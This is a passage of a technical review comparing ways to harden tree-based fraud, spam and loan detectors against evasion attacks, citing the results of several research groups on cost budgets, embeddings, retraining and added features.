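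In practice, training scores a split by its impurity or loss instead of counting errors. Finding the worst case exactly is slow, because k records that could cross the threshold give 2^k possible outcomes. Chen and colleagues take these records one at a time and put each on whichever side gives the split a worse score. This is fast but can miss the worst outcome. The limits they tested apply to each feature separately, so the training doesn't account for relations between features, such as the instalment formula.

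Chen and colleagues trained 19 hardened detectors on Twitter spam data, and the best had an evasion cost 10.6 times that of a normally trained detector. They also report higher accuracy, fewer false alarms and a higher evasion cost than an earlier algorithm achieved with L∞ budgets, but this comparison changes the algorithm as well as the threat model. When they gave both algorithms the same L∞ threat model on four other datasets, the average distance to the nearest evasion was greater with the new algorithm, by 25% for boosted trees and 70% for random forests.

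The spam detector with per-feature limits cost about 24% more to evade than the one it was compared with earlier, under the first set of weights. The new, better algorithm alone might explain a gain of that size. Training both detectors with it would separate its effect from that of the limits.

Wider limits generally reduced accuracy and increased false alarms, but they didn't always make the detector harder to evade. Assuming a stronger attacker than the real one can therefore reduce accuracy without making evasion harder.

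TREANT, the method by Calzavara and colleagues, also considers the attacker at each step of building a tree, but all of the attacker's changes draw on one budget. In their credit-card example, each cut of 4,000 to a bill uses 10 units. Suppose the attacker has 60 units and training considers a threshold of 25,000. The attacker can move a bill of 30,000 below the threshold with 20 units and a bill of 45,000 with 60. A bill of 50,000 would need 70, so training can assume it stays above the threshold.

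The method also uses attack invariance to try to stop later splits from undoing the protection of earlier ones. Calzavara and colleagues report that, on three datasets, the method produced ensembles that were accurate, almost unaffected by evasion attacks and better than those from earlier adversarial training methods. Chen and colleagues object that finding which records can cross a threshold generally requires checking combinations of rules, which is slow.

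### Categories that cost too much to change

The most direct comparison between realistic and L-p hardening of trees comes from *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*. An embedding replaces each category with a short list of numbers. The researchers learn these numbers with a neural network and then give them to an ordinary tree program:

1. They train the network on unaltered records, with the embeddings held fixed.
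2. They attack the records within a dollar budget and adjust only the embeddings to reduce the network's errors. They alternate between these two steps.
3. They merge embeddings that lie very close together, replacing each group with its average.
4. They train the trees on the merged embeddings in the usual way.

Merging matters because a tree can place a threshold between two almost identical numbers. Without merging, the embeddings barely helped the trees. Ideally, categories that an attacker can cheaply swap end up looking the same, while those that are expensive to swap remain distinct. The researchers also sort numerical features into ten bins and treat these as categories.

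Tests of the method used IEEE-CIS with an attack budget of $10, a bank's credit applications (BAF) with a budget of $1, and simulated card payments (Credit) with a budget of $100. Each pair of figures is the percentage of correct decisions before and after the attack. LightGBM is a gradient-boosting program, and a stump is a tree with one split.

| Model | Training | IEEE-CIS | BAF | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
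| Random forest | ordinary | 83.6 / 48.0 | 72.3 / 42.8 | 78.0 / 55.2 |
| Random forest | L∞ | 69.0 / 69.0 | 61.3 / 61.3 | – |
| Random forest | embeddings | 81.0 / 81.0 | 65.8 / 65.8 | 73.4 / 66.7 |
| LightGBM | ordinary | 81.2 / 53.9 | 74.1 / 49.2 | 83.1 / 69.9 |
| LightGBM | embeddings | 79.3 / 78.5 | 68.1 / 67.5 | 79.6 / 72.5 |
| Boosted stumps | ordinary | 66.9 / 44.7 | 74.1 / 46.8 | 82.1 / 70.9 |
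| Boosted stumps | L1 | 52.4 / 11.1 | 64.8 / 33.5 | 61.7 / 61.3 |
| Boosted stumps | embeddings | 66.3 / 66.3 | 68.1 / 67.7 | 80.6 / 71.4 |

On IEEE-CIS, L∞ training lowered the forest's accuracy by 14.6 percentage points, while training with the embeddings lowered it by 2.6 and left it 12 points better under attack. The reason may be that some changes are too expensive for the attacker. An attacker with $10 can't afford another stolen card, and some email domains cost $50 or are no longer available to new users. The embeddings let the forest keep using the card and email domain information. The L∞ forest seems to have discarded it, since its accuracy is close to the 68.5% that Kireev and colleagues got by removing the features an attacker can change, although their model and data preparation were different.

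The L1 results look even worse for L-p hardening, because the hardened stumps did worse than ordinary stumps on all three datasets, both before and after the attack. But an accuracy of 52.4% on balanced data is barely better than guessing, so the training may have failed on data with this many columns. The L1 training also took almost four hours on IEEE-CIS, compared with under ten minutes for the embeddings and stumps together.

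Whether the embeddings are worth using depends on how many fraudsters attack. The test changes only fraudulent records, so accuracy falls steadily as more fraudsters try to evade the model. Hardening improves overall accuracy once the share who attack exceeds

loss of accuracy before the attack ÷ (that loss + gain in accuracy under attack)

For LightGBM, this share is about 7% on IEEE-CIS (1.9 ÷ 26.5), 25% on BAF and 57% on Credit. These shares assume equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine records, as in the tests. In real use, genuine records greatly outnumber fraudulent ones, so any extra false alarms would matter more. The attack used a greedy search, which can miss evasions.

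### Retraining on valid evasions

Another way to harden a model is to generate evasions, label them with the correct class and retrain on them. Simonetto and colleagues retrained their four random forests on valid evasions from MoEvA2, their genetic search, then attacked them with MoEvA2 again. They also tried adding computed columns to the data, with and without retraining. The table gives constrained success rates.

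| Defence | LCLD (loans) | CTU-13 (botnets) | Malware | Phishing addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.51% | 5.41% | 39.30% | 31.89% |
| Retraining | 3.90% | 4.67% | 37.69% | 22.14% |
| Added columns | 19.73% | 6.63% | 28.52% | 20.99% |
| Both | 0.77% | 4.67% | 28.98% | 15.94% |

Retraining reduced the number of successful attacks on the loan data from about 1,660 out of 4,000 to 156, but made almost no difference on malware. The retraining examples had only a quarter of the distance budget of the later attack, so the malware forest may have learned to resist only smaller changes. That can't fully explain the difference, because the loan examples had the same budgets.

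Simonetto and colleagues didn't retrain a forest on invalid evasions, so these results can't show whether using valid ones made the difference. They also don't report how retraining affected the forests' accuracy on unaltered records.

Their tests on a neural network for loans show that retraining on valid examples from one attack may give little protection against another. They retrained the network on evasions from either C-PGD, their gradient attack, or MoEvA2, using the same number of examples from the same original loans. MoEvA2's success rate fell from 97.48% to 94.90% after retraining on C-PGD's evasions and to 85.20% after retraining on its own. Similarly, a forest that resists MoEvA2 may remain vulnerable to other attacks, and so may the bank's retrained overdraft forest.

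Melo and colleagues report the effect of hardening on accuracy for a LightGBM model trained on a payment network's own data. They assigned a cost to each action a fraudster could take, with advice from fraud experts. Making all the largest changes together has a total cost of 100.

| Action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Hide the network address | 3 |
| Fake the location | 4 |
| Change the time | up to 18 |
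| Change the amount | up to 26 |
| Change only the card's identifier | 33 |
| Switch to an entirely different card | 49 |

In each round of training, the program alters 5% of the fraudulent payments within a cost limit, updates the totals and averages that depend on them, and adds trees to the model until it stops improving. It then attacks the new model and starts the next round.

The score measures how well a model ranks payments when at most 1% of genuine ones may raise an alert, and higher is better. On unaltered payments, the original model scored 0.42 and the hardened models scored 4% to 7% lower, or about 0.39 to 0.40. But the hardened models avoided a drop of about 30% under moderate attacks. Under the most aggressive attacks, the original model did no better than guessing.

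A model hardened with a limit of 30, which rules out any change of card, resisted small attacks better than models hardened with higher limits. Limits of 65 and 82 gave similar protection, probably because both allow a full card switch. The actions included in training therefore seem to matter more than the size of the limit. But Melo and colleagues used the same kinds of change in training and testing, and they didn't compare their method with L-p hardening.

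### Harder to evade, or only slower to search?

Each column added in Simonetto and colleagues' second defence combines two features that the attacker can change. The column is 1 if exactly one of the two features is at or above its average, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the average loan is $15,000 and the average income is $70,000. An applicant who earns $50,000 and asks for $18,000 has a 1 in this column. If they ask for $14,000 instead, both features are below average and the column must change to 0. An attack that leaves it at 1 produces an invalid record.

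This rule excludes no real loans. The lender's software calculates the column, so an applicant who asks to borrow less automatically gets the correct value. The new columns can protect the lender only if they change the forest's decisions. Otherwise, they only make the tester's search harder.

Some of the measured protection may come from the distance budget, which on LCLD was too small to allow a change to any yes/no column. If the new columns count towards the distance, the attack can't move one of the paired features across its average, because that would flip a new column and exceed the budget. A real applicant can still make that change.

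The larger budget of 4.0 on CTU-13 may also have been too small. The researchers' formula seems to pair 19 features with each other, so moving one of them across its average would change 18 columns and add a distance of at least √18, or about 4.24. This might help explain why the added columns reduced MoEvA2's success against the CTU-13 neural network from 100% to 0%. Against the forest, MoEvA2's successes rose slightly, from 21 records to 26.

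There is some evidence that hardening slows the search. MoEvA2 reached a success rate of 84% after 12 generations against the undefended loan network, but needed about 100 against the defended ones. Simonetto and colleagues also report that the defences lowered the success rate at which the attack levels off. They show this only for the neural network, so the forest results could reflect fewer evasions, a slower search or both. A slower search would still help against an outsider who can make only a few queries.

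An exact solver could settle the question for a forest small enough to solve. Let a be 1 if the amount is at or above its average, b be 1 if the income is, and e be the new column. Four linear conditions then define e:

e ≤ a + b, e ≥ a − b, e ≥ b − a and e ≤ 2 − a − b

The solver should leave e out of the distance, since changing it takes the attacker no extra effort. If the solver still finds fewer evasions than in the original forest, the new columns have made the forest harder to evade.

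### Protecting the records worth attacking

The dollar budgets in these defences are the same for every record. Kireev and colleagues also tried training against their profit-seeking attacker, whose budget grows with the value of each record.

With a fixed budget, hardening had mixed results against profit-seeking attackers. On IEEE-CIS, it helped, but with a budget of $30 it reduced accuracy so much that removing the attacker's features was the better choice. On HomeCredit, it helped little, and with a budget of $4,000 the attacker's profit rose.

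That rise may be partly due to the measure, which is the average profit from successful attacks. Suppose an attacker can evade the model on a $100,000 loan and a $900,000 loan. If hardening stops only the attack on the smaller loan, the average profit rises from $500,000 to $900,000, ignoring costs, although the attacker's total profit falls. Kireev and colleagues conclude that in some cases fixed-budget training is a poor defence against profit-seeking attackers. The total profit across all loans would be better evidence for that conclusion.

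Training with value-based budgets was effective against both kinds of attacker. On HomeCredit, even a model trained only against attackers who wanted at least $1 million in profit reduced attack success by 40% without affecting accuracy. However, the defender has to estimate what each record is worth to the attacker.

These results are for neural networks, and the training method needs gradients, so it can't harden trees directly. But the limits Chen and colleagues use when choosing splits can vary by record. A bank could base them on the payment amount, so that training assumes a fraudster will buy another $20 card only for payments worth more than $20.
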